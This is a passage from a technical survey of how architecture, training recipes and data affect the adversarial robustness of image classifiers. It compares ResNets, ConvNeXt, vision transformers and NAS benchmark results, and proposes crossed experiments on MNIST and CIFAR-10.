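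## Does architecture matter when data and training are the same?

At initialization, a network's vulnerability depends mainly on its number of input values and hardly at all on how its layers are arranged. Training could change that, because different architectures may learn different features from the same images. To test this, researchers train several architectures on the same dataset with the same method, then run the same attack on each.

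After standard training, robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budgets is often close to zero whatever the architecture, so there is little to compare. The undefended networks that Pan and Zufelt attacked on ImageNet and the vision transformers that Ortega Caro and colleagues studied all scored too low to rank.

Differences between architectures are clearer after adversarial training. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022) tested ImageNet classifiers against an attacker who can repaint one 16-by-16-pixel square in a 224-by-224-pixel image. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 images. The adversarially trained versions were trained to resist small changes to every pixel rather than repainted squares.

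| Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S, a vision transformer | 0.0% | 21.4% |
| XCiT-S, a transformer with some convolutional layers | 4.1% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2% | 14.5% |

DeiT-S ranks last with standard training and first with adversarial training, so a ranking of undefended networks can be a poor guide to how the same architectures compare with a defence.

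### A common curve and a search for better networks

An early result seemed to leave little room for architecture. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, measured adversarial error, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack. For small budgets, it followed the same kind of curve in every network they tried:

adversarial error ≈ A × ε^B

Under FGSM and PGD attacks, the exponent B was between 0.9 and 1.3 for linear, fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so doubling a small perturbation budget roughly doubled the error. B was 1.2 even on the training images of a network that had memorized MNIST digits with shuffled labels.

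In their explanation, a classifier gives each class a score and chooses the class with the highest, so an attack succeeds when it closes the gap between the top two scores. A small attack narrows this gap by an amount proportional to ε. In every network they examined, small gaps of different sizes were about equally common. If 2% of images have a gap below 0.1, for example, about 4% have a gap below 0.2, so an attack twice as large fools about twice as many images.

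The exponent B is nearly universal, but the factor A varies between networks. At a budget of 0.2/255, only a twentieth of the usual 4/255 for ImageNet, ImageNet networks lost between 10 and 25 points of accuracy on the same images. The most vulnerable network therefore lost 2.5 times as much accuracy as the least vulnerable, but the networks differed in training as well as architecture.

Cubuk and colleagues then used neural architecture search, in which a program proposes networks, trains them briefly and uses the results to propose better ones. They rewarded accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 instead of the usual clean accuracy. They trained each candidate for 10 epochs on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, attacking half of every batch with PGD, then enlarged the best candidate and trained it for 100 epochs.

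The robust network's accuracy under PGD was 50.1%, which Cubuk and colleagues describe as 17% higher than that of a network from an ordinary search. The other network's accuracy was therefore about 33% or 43%, depending on whether they meant percentage points or a relative increase. The robust network had fewer weights, 3.5 million compared with 4.9 million. It also performed about as well under PGD as Mądry and colleagues' widely used CIFAR-10 network, which scored 50.0%, and its clean accuracy was 5.9 points higher.

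Among 9,360 candidate networks from a version of the search that trained on one-step attacks, robust accuracy was strongly related to clean accuracy but only weakly to the number of weights. Larger networks may therefore often look more robust because they are more accurate. But robust accuracy still varied among candidates with more than 85% clean accuracy, by 22 points from worst to best, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The standard deviation is the better guide to a typical difference, because the full range depends on a few extreme networks. These candidates had trained for only 10 epochs, so some may simply have learned faster than others.

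### Blocks, depth and width

In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained more than 1,200 residual networks, changing one part at a time to see which parts help, which an architecture search can leave unclear even when it finds a better network. A residual network has a first layer, called the stem, followed by several stages. Each stage is a series of blocks, and each block contains a few convolutional layers and a shortcut around them. Depth is the number of blocks, and width is the number of channels.

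They started from the basic block, which has two 3-by-3 convolutions, and made four changes:

- a bottleneck, which reduces the number of channels before the 3-by-3 convolution and increases it afterwards
- parallel groups, which split that convolution into several smaller ones
- a hierarchy, in which the output of one small convolution feeds into the next
- squeeze-and-excitation, which strengthens or weakens each channel according to the content of all the channels, here with an additional shortcut around it.

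The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies at a budget of 8/255 as they added the changes to a large network.

| Block | Weights | PGD | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 267 million | 56.78% | 54.52% |
| Bottleneck | 265 million | 57.49% | 55.07% |
| With parallel groups | 265 million | 57.50% | 55.53% |
| With a hierarchy | 262 million | 59.48% | 56.94% |
| With squeeze-and-excitation | 270 million | 60.48% | 57.78% |

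The new block raised accuracy by 3.7 points under PGD and 3.3 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, with almost the same number of weights and the same amount of computation. The hierarchy contributed most. Without the extra shortcut, squeeze-and-excitation lowered accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack by 0.55 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that it suppresses or amplifies some channels too much.

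The depth experiment covered all 343 combinations of seven depths across three stages, and the width experiment covered all 512 combinations of eight widths. The rank correlation with robust accuracy was 0.56 for depth and 0.22 for width. The paper calls neither correlation substantial, although 0.56 is at least moderate. The distribution of blocks and channels across the stages also mattered, and the most robust networks had relatively few of both in the last stage.

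For a fixed amount of computation, deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones. Huang and colleagues measure depth as the total number of blocks across all stages and width as the sum of the stages' width factors, and recommend that depth make up 70% of the combined total. Robustness fell quickly above 70%. In WRN-70-16, a large wide residual network that many defences use, each of the three stages has 11 blocks and a width factor of 16, so depth makes up 33/(33 + 48), or 41%.

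Combining the new block with the new proportions produced a network with 147 million weights that reached 56.29% accuracy under AutoAttack. WRN-70-16, which has 267 million weights and needs about as much computation, reached 52.80% with the same training. The smallest network in the new family, with 19.2 million weights, also beat WRN-70-16, reaching 54.42%. Enlarging the standard design from 36.5 million to 267 million weights raised accuracy by only 1.1 points.

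### Rebuilding ResNet-50 at the same size

Many architecture studies let the number of weights grow, so the extra weights could explain part of the gain. In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained more than 150 networks on ImageNet and, in most comparisons, kept them close to ResNet-50's 26 million weights. To save time, they used adversarial training with one-step attacks and only 15 epochs. With this training, ResNet-50 had 30.43% accuracy under PGD at 4/255.

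The same group proposed or cited reasons for many of the effects, some of them in a later paper, *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023). The table lists the effect of each change by itself.

| Change to ResNet-50 | Proposed reason for the effect | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| More blocks, fewer channels, one block in the last stage | A smaller last stage limits how fast the output can change with the input | +2.9 points |
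| Shrinking the image later in the network | The first layers discard less detail | +2.7 points |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | The network adjusts channels according to one another | +2.2 points |
| SiLU in place of ReLU | A smooth function gives more useful gradients in training | +3.6 points |
| Spreading out the pixels each filter reads | A wider view gives the attacker a larger area to work with | −2.1 points |

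ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero. SiLU has a similar shape, but its slope changes smoothly. Three other changes helped: more channels in the first layer (+1.6), convolutions in two groups (+1.7) and removing the first normalization layer from each block (+1.2).

The individual gains from the seven helpful changes add up to 15.9 points, but a network with all seven gained only 9.5, so their benefits partly overlap. Some changes even interfered with each other. Using SiLU inside the squeeze-and-excitation block helped when the other layers used ReLU, but lowered robust accuracy by 1.2 points when those layers used SiLU.

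With longer, multi-step adversarial training, the rebuilt network reached 44.14% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 34.96% for a ResNet-50 trained with the same settings. Its clean accuracy was also higher (70.17% compared with 63.87%), but that does not explain the whole gain, because it also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy under attack (63% compared with 55%).

*Robust Principles* turns the finding on depth and width into a rule. For each stage except the last, divide the number of channels in the 3-by-3 convolutions by the number of blocks, then average the results. For ResNet-50, this gives

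(64/3 + 128/4 + 256/6) / 3 = 32

The most robust networks had an average ratio of channels to blocks between 7.5 and 13.5. The rebuilt network's ratio is about 9, averaged over three stages with 36 channels and 5 blocks, 72 channels and 8 blocks, and 140 channels and 13 blocks.

The researchers also tested their explanation for the first layers. A convolutional network can cut an image into separate patches, as vision transformers do, if its first filters each read a 4-by-4 square and move 4 pixels at a time. Robust accuracy with such a layer was 31.68%, and it rose steadily to 33.20% as they reduced the step from 4 pixels to 1, which made neighbouring squares overlap more. This supports the idea that early layers can shrink an image too abruptly.

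Chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall gain. Peng and colleagues trained each stage of this rebuild three times, and robust accuracy rose from 30.59% to 39.65%, with standard deviations of at most 0.31 points. But the gain depends on the training loss. They applied the same principles to WRN-28-10, a smaller wide residual network, and trained both versions on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, the redesign gained 3.5 points with ordinary adversarial training but only 0.3 with TRADES. TRADES penalizes mistakes on clean images and adds a second penalty when the outputs for the clean and attacked versions of an image differ:

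loss = L(f(x), y) + β × KL(f(x), f(x′))

Here x′ is the attacked image, KL measures the difference between the two outputs, and β sets the weight of the second penalty.

Peng and colleagues' results on squeeze-and-excitation also conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, who found that the ordinary version reduced robustness on CIFAR-10. It improved robustness on ImageNet. Peng and colleagues suspect that the conflict comes from the reduction ratio, a setting that controls how much the component compresses channel information. In their tests on wide residual networks, only ratios above 32 did worse than no squeeze-and-excitation. But Huang and colleagues measured a loss of robustness at a ratio of 16, so the ratio does not fully explain the conflict.

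### From ResNet to ConvNeXt

ConvNeXt is a convolutional network whose designers changed a ResNet step by step to make it more like a transformer, aiming for clean accuracy. Croce and Hein repeated the steps to see how each affected robustness, using the same 16-epoch adversarial training on ImageNet for every network. They trained only against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 but also tested against ℓ2 changes of up to 2.

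| Network | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| With GELU, another smooth replacement for ReLU | 29.6% | 13.6% |
| With a first layer that reads separate patches | 27.4% | 35.4% |
| With GELU and patches | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| The same, with wider layers whose filters each read one channel | 35.0% | 38.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.9% | 29.5% |

The whole conversion raised ℓ∞ robustness by 9.8 points. GELU alone raised it by 1.5 points and patches alone lowered it by 0.7, yet together they raised it by 5.3. That is more than the sum of their separate effects, whereas the combined changes in RobArch added less than the sum of theirs. How much a component helps therefore depends on the rest of the network.

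The patches had their largest effect on ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in training. Croce and Hein conjecture that reading separate patches works like reducing the input's dimension, which makes ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks more alike, so training against one should give more protection against the other. The ℓ2 length of a change can be up to √d times its ℓ∞ size, where d is the number of values. With three channels, √d is 388 for a whole ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels, but only 6.9 for a patch of 4 by 4 pixels.

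Some of the later steps reduced robustness. An inverted bottleneck, which increases the number of channels inside the block instead of reducing it, lowered ℓ∞ robustness from 35.5% to 33.3%. Removing some activation and normalization layers lowered it to 31.5%. With only 1,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a single drop of this size is weak evidence. But Peng and colleagues also found that inverted bottlenecks and fewer activation layers reduced robustness, and Huang and colleagues found no network size at which the inverted bottleneck was the best block.

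The advantage persisted with longer training. After 100 epochs, ConvNeXt-T reached 46.2%, compared with 36.7% for a ResNet-50 with GELU. Adding patches and one-channel filters to that ResNet-50 raised its result to 44.0%, so these two changes account for most of the difference.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

In 2021, Shao and colleagues suggested that vision transformers with standard training resist ℓ∞ attacks better than ResNets. Other researchers reported that transformers were more vulnerable to attacks that repaint a square patch of the image. That same year, Bai and colleagues argued that such differences could disappear when the networks were trained in similar ways.

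The clearest evidence for this comes from a matched pair of models that they adversarially trained, a transformer (DeiT-S, 22 million weights) and a convolutional network (ResNet-50 with GELU, 26 million weights). Under AutoAttack on ImageNet, the transformer's accuracy was 35.50% and the convolutional network's was 35.51%, according to figures that Peng and colleagues collected for RobArch.

Transformers looked much weaker than convolutional networks against attacks that repaint squares of an image, largely because the attack used was weak. Fu and colleagues had reported accuracies under attack of 6.25% for DeiT-S, a transformer, and 24.00% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Croce and Hein tried every position on two grids, kept the most promising fifth, and attacked those for longer. Accuracy fell to 0.0% and 1.2%, though on different test images, and the gap shrank from almost 18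 points to about one.

Newer designs improved both families by more than the gap between them. These are AutoAttack accuracies for adversarially trained ImageNet networks of similar size, at 4/255:

| Network | Type | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | Attention | 35.50% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | Convolution | 35.51% |
| XCiT-S12 | Attention with some convolution | 41.78% |
| RobArch's smallest network | Convolution | 44.14% |

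The two purely convolutional networks differ by almost 9 points, so we can infer little about a network's robustness from its use of convolution. The details of its design and training matter more.

The matched pair also differed greatly in robustness to attacks not used in their training. In Croce and Hein's tests, DeiT-S kept 40.1% accuracy under an ℓ2 budget of 2, while a ResNet-50 from the same group kept 15.6%. Attention is not necessarily the reason, since giving a ResNet-50 a first layer that processes separate patches raised its ℓ2 robustness from 16.7% to 35.4% without adding attention.

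More recent comparisons have not produced a clear winner. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned convolutional, attention-based and hybrid networks on six small datasets, then ranked them on clean images, attacks in three norms, and common problems such as blur and noise. A convolutional network came first on every dataset. ConvNeXt-base ranked first overall, followed by two versions of the hybrid CoAtNet-2. Hybrids did best among small networks. In the 2026 comparison of ImageNet classifiers under AutoAttack, XCiT-S12 beat a wide residual network by only seven images in 1,000.

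The 2025 ranking is useful for choosing a network to fine-tune but does not isolate the effect of architecture. The networks had different kinds of pretraining. The researchers gave each one the same amount of computation for tuning rather than the same number of trials, which may have disadvantaged networks that need more computation to train. All had at most about 90 million weights, and the researchers note that attention-based networks may do better at larger sizes.

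### How training can pass for architecture

A researcher who attacks two downloaded networks is comparing their data and training as well as their architectures. New architectures usually come with new training recipes, so the recipe's effect can easily be mistaken for the architecture's.

The optimizer, the rule that uses gradients to update the weights, can determine whether an architecture appears robust. ConvNeXt-T was the most robust network in Croce and Hein's experiments, but in RobArch's fast training, neither it nor Swin-T, a vision transformer, was robust at all. Peng and colleagues suggest that the optimizer and learning rate were the cause, because such networks usually need very small learning rates and the AdamW optimizer, which Croce and Hein had used.

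Training length can affect robustness almost as much as a new architecture. The table compares Croce and Hein's short and long adversarial training, which also differed in other settings, such as the number of attack steps.

| Network | 16 epochs | 100 epochs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 29.6% | 36.7% | 7.1 points |
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.9% | 46.2% | 8.3 points |

With equal training, ConvNeXt-T leads ResNet-50 by 8.3 points after the short run and 9.5 points after the long one. Comparing a ConvNeXt-T from the long run with a ResNet-50 from the short one would give a lead of 16.6 points, but nearly half of that would be due to the difference in training.

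Differences in data augmentation can distort comparisons in the same way, since training recipes for transformers often use more augmentation than older recipes for ResNets. Bai and colleagues found that the two families were similarly robust to attacks that repaint square patches of an image when both were trained with similar augmentation.

Models with the same architecture can perform differently depending on their pretraining data. In the 2025 guide, three versions of ConvNeXt-tiny were pretrained on different combinations of ImageNet and the larger ImageNet-22k. After fine-tuning with TRADES, their accuracies, averaged over all datasets and kinds of test, were 55%, 52% and 50%. ConvNeXt-base, which has about three times as many weights, averaged 66% after the same pretraining as the weakest of the three, so size mattered more here than the choice of pretraining data. The amount of fine-tuning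 mattered still more, since the best result after 5 epochs instead of 50 was only about 41%.

The choice of loss can also favour some architectures over others. In the same study, TRADES improved the average ranking of convolutional and hybrid networks but made no difference to that of attention-based networks. Convolutional networks would therefore look better in a comparison that used only TRADES than in one that used only ordinary adversarial training.

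Using the same training recipe for every network does not fully solve the problem, because the recipe may suit some networks better than others. The results show how well each design works under those conditions. The 2025 guide instead tuned the recipe separately for each network, which comes closer to measuring the best that each design can do.

### Extra data and the RobustBench leaders

Extra training images can improve robustness far more than redesigning the network. In *Robust Principles*, Peng and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 alone and on CIFAR-10 plus images from a generator trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255.

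| Network | Generated images | Original design | Redesigned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | None | 48.45% | 51.96% | 3.5 points |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 61.66% | 65.11% | 3.5 points |
| WRN-70-16 | None | 50.19% | 52.13% | 1.9 points |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 65.02% | 66.33% | 1.3 points |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.4 points |

Adding 50 million generated images raised the original WRN-70-16's robust accuracy by 20.5 points, although the training recipe also changed. The gain from the redesign shrank as the data grew, but only in this large network. The redesign helped WRN-28-10 as much with a million generated images as with none. The redesigned WRN-28-10, with 37 million weights, matched the robust accuracy of an original WRN-70-16 seven times its size.

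Peng and colleagues' network, with 71.07% robust accuracy, led the CIFAR-10 ranking on RobustBench when they published it in 2023. It beat the original WRN-70-16 with the same training by 0.4 points, so data and computation contributed much more to its rank than the redesign did. Huang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier progress without extra data. The best CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.04% to 60.07% over several years, mainly through better training, though the networks also grew. The new architecture from Huang and colleagues added another point.

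On ImageNet, RobArch's largest network led in 2023. The previous leader was the XCiT family, and both families come in three sizes:

| Weights | XCiT | RobArch |
|---|---|---|
| 26 million | 41.78% | 44.14% |
| 46 million | 45.24% | 46.26% |
| 104 million | 47.60% | 48.94% |

Switching from XCiT to RobArch gained between 1.0 and 2.4 points, though the training recipes also differed. Making the models in either family four times as large gained about 5 or 6 points. Newer entries may have overtaken the 2023 leaders on both datasets, but a leaderboard position is weak evidence about architecture unless the entries above and below it used the same data and training.

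### Ten times the data or ten times the weights

*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, compared the effects of data and model size across 36 vision models. Their training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, and the models learned from labels, from unlabelled images, or by contrastive learning. On average, ten times as much data lowered the success rate of attacks by about 3.2%, and a model ten times as large lowered it by about 13.4%.

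If these are percentage points, the data would have to grow about 15,000-fold to have the same effect as a tenfold increase in model size. The range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images spans an increase only slightly larger than that.

But size is only one part of architecture. These averages also cover existing models that differed in design and training method, so large models may share other advantages. Data quality also mattered, since some models trained on carefully selected images, such as DINOv2, did better than others trained on much more data.

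The attacks also differed from those in the other studies. They were random perturbations, two kinds of geometric mask, changes to objects in the picture, common corruptions such as blur, and style changes such as drawings in place of photographs. None of them used a model's gradients to search for the worst permitted change. A model can withstand random noise and still fail under a much smaller change found with PGD, so we can't infer from these figures whether more data or a larger model would help more against PGD or AutoAttack. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with generated images, which did use AutoAttack, data had the larger effect. Adding a million generated images to WRN-28-10's training raised its accuracy by 13.2 points, while switching to WRN-70-16, which is seven times as large, without the added images raised it by 1.7.

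## How can the effects be separated, and how large is each?

We can detect an interaction between the architecture and the data only if we vary both. In a crossed design, we train every architecture on every version of the data. Four architectures and four versions make 16 combinations, or cells, so we can compare the architectures on each version and the versions on each architecture.

### Dividing up the variation

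In a crossed design, we can write the result in each cell as a sum:

result = overall mean + architecture effect + data effect + remainder

An architecture's effect is the difference between its average vulnerability and the overall mean, and the effect of a version of the data is calculated the same way. The remainder of each result combines the interaction between the two factors with chance, such as a lucky set of starting weights. Repeating the runs can separate the interaction from chance, because only the interaction recurs in every run.

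Take again the invented networks A and B, with robust accuracies of 70% and 62% on dataset P and 40% and 52% on dataset Q. The overall mean is 56%. The data effects are +10 and −10 points, the architecture effects are −1 and +1, and the remainders are +5 or −5. If every cell has the same number of runs, the squares of these parts add up to the total variation:

- data: 4 × 10² = 400
- architecture: 4 × 1² = 4
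- remainder: 4 × 5² = 100.

The total is 504, so the data account for 79% of the variance, the architecture for 1% and the remainder for 20%.

### Image size and architecture

The resolution study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues uses a crossed design. The table shows their four networks with standard training on the Food-30 photographs. Each entry is the base-10 logarithm of the MSE (in millionths) needed to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Logarithms suit these data because they turn equal ratios into equal differences.

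| Network | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 1.10 | 0.48 | −0.02 | −0.35 | 0.30 |
| ResNet50 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| EfficientNet | 1.06 | 0.61 | 0.03 | −0.07 | 0.41 |
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.21 | 0.18 |
| Mean | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.09 | −0.10 | 0.37 |

Without an interaction, CLIP's value at 64 pixels would be 0.18 + 0.97 − 0.37 = 0.78. The actual value is 0.60, so the remainder is −0.18.

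The column means differ from the overall mean by 0.60, 0.15, −0.28 and −0.47. The variation due to resolution is therefore

4 × (0.60² + 0.15² + 0.28² + 0.47²) = 2.73

The same calculation gives 0.36 for the architecture, and the total is 3.26. Resolution therefore accounts for 84% of the variance and the architecture for 11%, leaving 5%. The geometric mean of the MSE falls about 12-fold from 64 to 400 pixels, while the most and least robust networks differ by a factor of 2.6.

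These shares follow from the published MSEs but are not findings of the study. They also change a great deal with the measure, the range of sizes, the training and the dataset:

| Dataset and training | Sizes | Measure | Resolution | Architecture | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30, standard | All four | MSE | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| Food-30, standard | All four | ℓ2 length | 53% | 32% | 15% |
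| Food-30, standard | 256 and 400 only | MSE | 22% | 72% | 6% |
| Food-30, adversarial | All four | MSE | 26% | 72% | 2% |
| ResynthDB, standard | All four | MSE | 67% | 22% | 11% |
| ResynthDB, standard | All four | ℓ2 length | 3% | 66% | 31% |

Switching from MSE to ℓ2 length changes only the effect of resolution, because at any one image size it rescales every network's result in the same way. On Food-30 the effect reverses, with the average length needed for an attack rising 1.8-fold from 64 to 400 pixels. On ResynthDB, the set of generated pictures, the effect almost disappears, so whether resolution or architecture appears to be the main factor there depends on the measure.

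How important each factor appears also depends on how widely the experiment varies it. A 6-fold increase in image side length can produce a larger effect than an increase from 256 to 400 pixels, and testing four similar networks would make the architecture look unimportant. A share of variance describes only the networks and images in the experiment, so it needs to be reported with the size of each effect.

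On Food-30, adversarial training reversed which of the two factors had the larger effect, because it helped some networks far more than others. At 64 pixels, it multiplied the MSE needed to fool ResNet50 by 23, but the MSE needed to fool CLIP by only 1.6. Part of this difference may come from how well the training recipe suited each network. CLIP's image encoder was frozen, so adversarial training could presumably change only the small classifier on top.

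The study trained one network per cell, so the remainder includes both interaction and random variation. The architecture share also includes the difference in pretraining between CLIP and the other three networks. Resolution is only one property of a dataset, so none of these shares measures how much the data matter overall.

### Dataset and architecture

Food-30 and ResynthDB can be compared more directly, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained the same four networks on both datasets at the same four sizes. Adding the dataset as a third factor gives these shares of the variance in the logarithm of the MSE:

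| Source of variation | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 56% | 49% |
| Dataset | 17% | 8% |
| Architecture | 10% | 10% |
| Interaction of architecture and dataset | 6% | 21% |
| Interaction of resolution and dataset | 3% | 6% |
| Remainder | 8% | 6% |

With standard training, the dataset accounts for 1.7 times as much variance as the architecture. This ratio is the same whether MSE or ℓ2 length is used, because both datasets use the same image sizes.

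With adversarial training, the interaction between architecture and dataset is larger than either main effect, mostly because of ResNet50. Averaged over the four sizes, the MSE needed to fool ResNet50 was 8.5 times the average of all four networks on Food-30, but only 0.56 times the average on ResynthDB. Its average over both datasets would therefore be a poor guide to its robustness on either one.

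Two datasets are too few for a general estimate. They differ in images, task, number of classes (30 and 10) and amount of training data, and the share attributed to the dataset combines the effects of all these differences. A third dataset could change the shares considerably.

### Do rankings carry over between datasets?

A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For the four adversarially trained networks, the rank correlation between Food-30 and ResynthDB is 0.8 at 64 pixels, −0.2 at 128, −0.4 at 256 and −0.6 at 400. With only four networks, each of these values could easily be due to chance, but they are consistent with the conclusion of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues that the most robust architecture depends on the task.

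Two much larger studies reached different answers using the same set of convolutional networks. Each network repeats a small module with six connections, and each connection can be one of five operations, such as a 3-by-3 convolution, a shortcut or nothing. This gives 15,625 designs, of which 6,466 are distinct. Both studies tested all of these on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, which contains ImageNet photographs from 120 classes, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels.

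In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) attacked networks with standard training. Under FGSM, the networks' rankings on the three datasets were positively correlated. Under the stronger attacks, which included PGD, the correlations were close to zero or negative.

In *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead trained every design with PGD three times on each of three datasets, about 58,000 networks in total. They ranked the designs by average robust accuracy under several attacks, and the rankings agreed well across the datasets.

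The difference in training probably explains much of this disagreement. Wu and colleagues used both sets of CIFAR-10 results to calculate how well robustness after standard training predicts robustness after adversarial training, at a budget of 8/255. The rank correlation was 0.93 under FGSM but only 0.38 under PGD. At that budget, PGD leaves most undefended networks with very little accuracy, so small and partly accidental differences determine their ranking.

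The agreement that Wu and colleagues found may also reflect how well the networks learn in general more than their robustness in particular. After adversarial training, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD was 0.985. A search based only on clean accuracy found designs that averaged 47.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 48.2% for the design with the highest average robust accuracy.

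With standard training, clean accuracy predicted robustness much less well. Jung and colleagues used the same kind of search and found designs with a clean accuracy of 94.7%, almost the best in the set. Under an adaptive form of PGD with a budget of only 1/255, these designs were 18.7% accurate, while the best design for that attack reached 54.0%. The number of weights does not explain such differences, since average accuracy over all the attacks and budgets ranged from 21% to 40% among 408 designs with the same number of weights.

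The set also contains very poor networks, including some with most of their connections removed. Such networks do badly on every dataset, which raises the rank correlation even if the order of the best networks changes. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that rankings by clean and robust accuracy agreed well among the weaker networks but less well among the best ones.

All three datasets consist of small photographs, and none of the designs is a transformer. Wu and colleagues' results are good evidence that if a convolutional design does badly under adversarial training on one set of small photographs, it will also do badly on another. They do not show that its rank would be the same on handwritten digits, or on larger images like those on which ResNet50 changed rank.

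### A test for the enlarged digits

A crossed design could also settle why converted MNIST digits gave lower robustness than the originals in the preliminary runs of Kunhardt and colleagues.

The test would use MNIST at 28 and 32 pixels a side, with one channel and with three, changing only the network's first layer. A convolutional network can take both image sizes if it averages its final convolutional outputs over the image before assigning a class. A fully connected network needs more first-layer weights for the larger images, but its other layers can stay the same.

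The three-channel networks would be initialized in two ways. In the first, every channel gets an identical copy of each kernel from the one-channel network, divided by three. In the second, the three channels' kernels start as independent random draws. With two image sizes, there would be two one-channel versions and four three-channel versions, six in all.

The experimenter would attack every trained network at up to three points: before any preprocessing, after the enlargement but before the copying, and after both. An ℓ∞ budget suits this comparison because neither copying nor ordinary bilinear enlargement can increase the largest change to a pixel. A later attacker can therefore reproduce the effect of any earlier attack within the same budget. If a later attack leaves the network more accurate than an earlier one does, it has missed some adversarial examples.

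| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Enlarged digits are less robust only when the attack follows the enlargement | The attacker can change more pixel values |
| Enlarged digits are less robust even when the attack comes first | The network learned something different from the enlarged digits |
| Three-channel digits are less robust only with independent kernels, and only when the attacker can change the copies separately | Differences between the kernels remain from the start of training |
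| Three-channel digits are less robust with both starts, even when the attack comes before the copying | The first layer learns faster with three copies |
| No version differs from the others | The architectures in the preliminary runs differed, or the difference was chance |

More than one cause could operate at once, in which case the sizes of the differences would show how much each contributes.

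If the network learned something different from the enlarged digits, there are two possible reasons. Enlarging a digit from 28 to 32 pixels softens the edges of the strokes by blending neighbouring values, and it also gives the network more inputs. Ding and colleagues found that softer digits were harder to defend. To separate the two effects, the experimenter could enlarge the digits to 32 pixels, shrink them back to 28 and train another network on the result. These digits would have softened edges but still only 784 values.

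The equal kernels also provide a check on the code. Suppose the experimenter matches the starting weights and the order of the images, and adjusts the first layer's learning rate and weight decay so that copying doesn't change the pace of learning. Gradient descent should then produce the same classifier as it does in the one-channel network. An ℓ∞ attacker should gain nothing from changing the three copies separately. Any difference larger than rounding error would point to a mistake in the code.

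Attacking the networks at several stages of training would also help. Weight decay gradually removes the differences between independent kernels, so the effect of these differences should be visible early and fade later. A gap that stays the same size throughout training would need another explanation.

### Adding the photographs

CIFAR-10 would add three kinds of image, all at 32 by 32 pixels: the colour photographs, grey versions with one channel, and grey versions with that channel copied into three. Each comparison would then change fewer things at once than the original one, which compared converted digits with colour photographs.

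| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs and copied grey ones | The colour information | The number of input values, the labels and the network |
| Copied grey photographs and one-channel grey ones | The number of channels and the first layer | The visible picture and the labels |
| Copied grey photographs and enlarged three-channel digits | The images and the labels | The number of input values, the copying and the network |

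The gap that Kunhardt and colleagues measured then splits into two parts:

(digits − colour photographs) = (digits − copied grey photographs) + (copied grey photographs − colour photographs)

Each term is the robustness of networks trained on those images, with the digits in their enlarged, three-channel form. If the second part is close to zero, colour contributes little, and the gap comes mainly from the other differences between digits and photographs. If it is large and positive, colour makes photographs harder to defend. If it is negative, colour helps the network more than it helps the attacker, as it seemed to in Laidlaw and Feizi's experiment.

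Copying may also affect the two datasets differently. If it lowers robustness by 2 points on both digits and photographs, the gap between the datasets is the same whether both have one channel or three. If it lowers robustness by 2 points on digits but 6 on photographs, the gap depends on the number of channels, and the experimenter should report it separately for one and three channels.

These comparisons still do not separate the effects of the images from those of the labels, since digits and objects differ in both. Separating them would require images with two possible sets of labels, such as the blended images in the 2021 study.

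### Attacks that work equally well in every cell

An attack that is weak against one architecture but not another makes the first look robust. FGSM is an especially unreliable test of undefended networks. The designs that Jung and colleagues' search chose for clean accuracy were 64% accurate under FGSM at 1/255, but 41% under PGD and 19% under PGD's adaptive form. Across all 6,466 undefended designs, Wu and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.49 between accuracy under FGSM and PGD at 8/255. After adversarial training the correlation was 0.998, so FGSM ranked those networks almost exactly as PGD did, although it still slightly overestimated their accuracy under attack.

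The proposed test would include undefended networks, so it needs PGD with many steps or, preferably, AutoAttack. If accuracy keeps falling when the experimenter adds steps or restarts the attack from new random points, the attack is still too weak.

Gradient masking can make even a strong attack fail. There are five common checks for it, which Wu and colleagues take from earlier work by Athalye and colleagues (their table states the third and fourth the wrong way round):

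- Attacks with many steps should fool at least as many images as one-step attacks.
- Attacks that use gradients should do at least as well as attacks that use only the network's outputs.
- An attack with no limit on the change should fool the network on every image.
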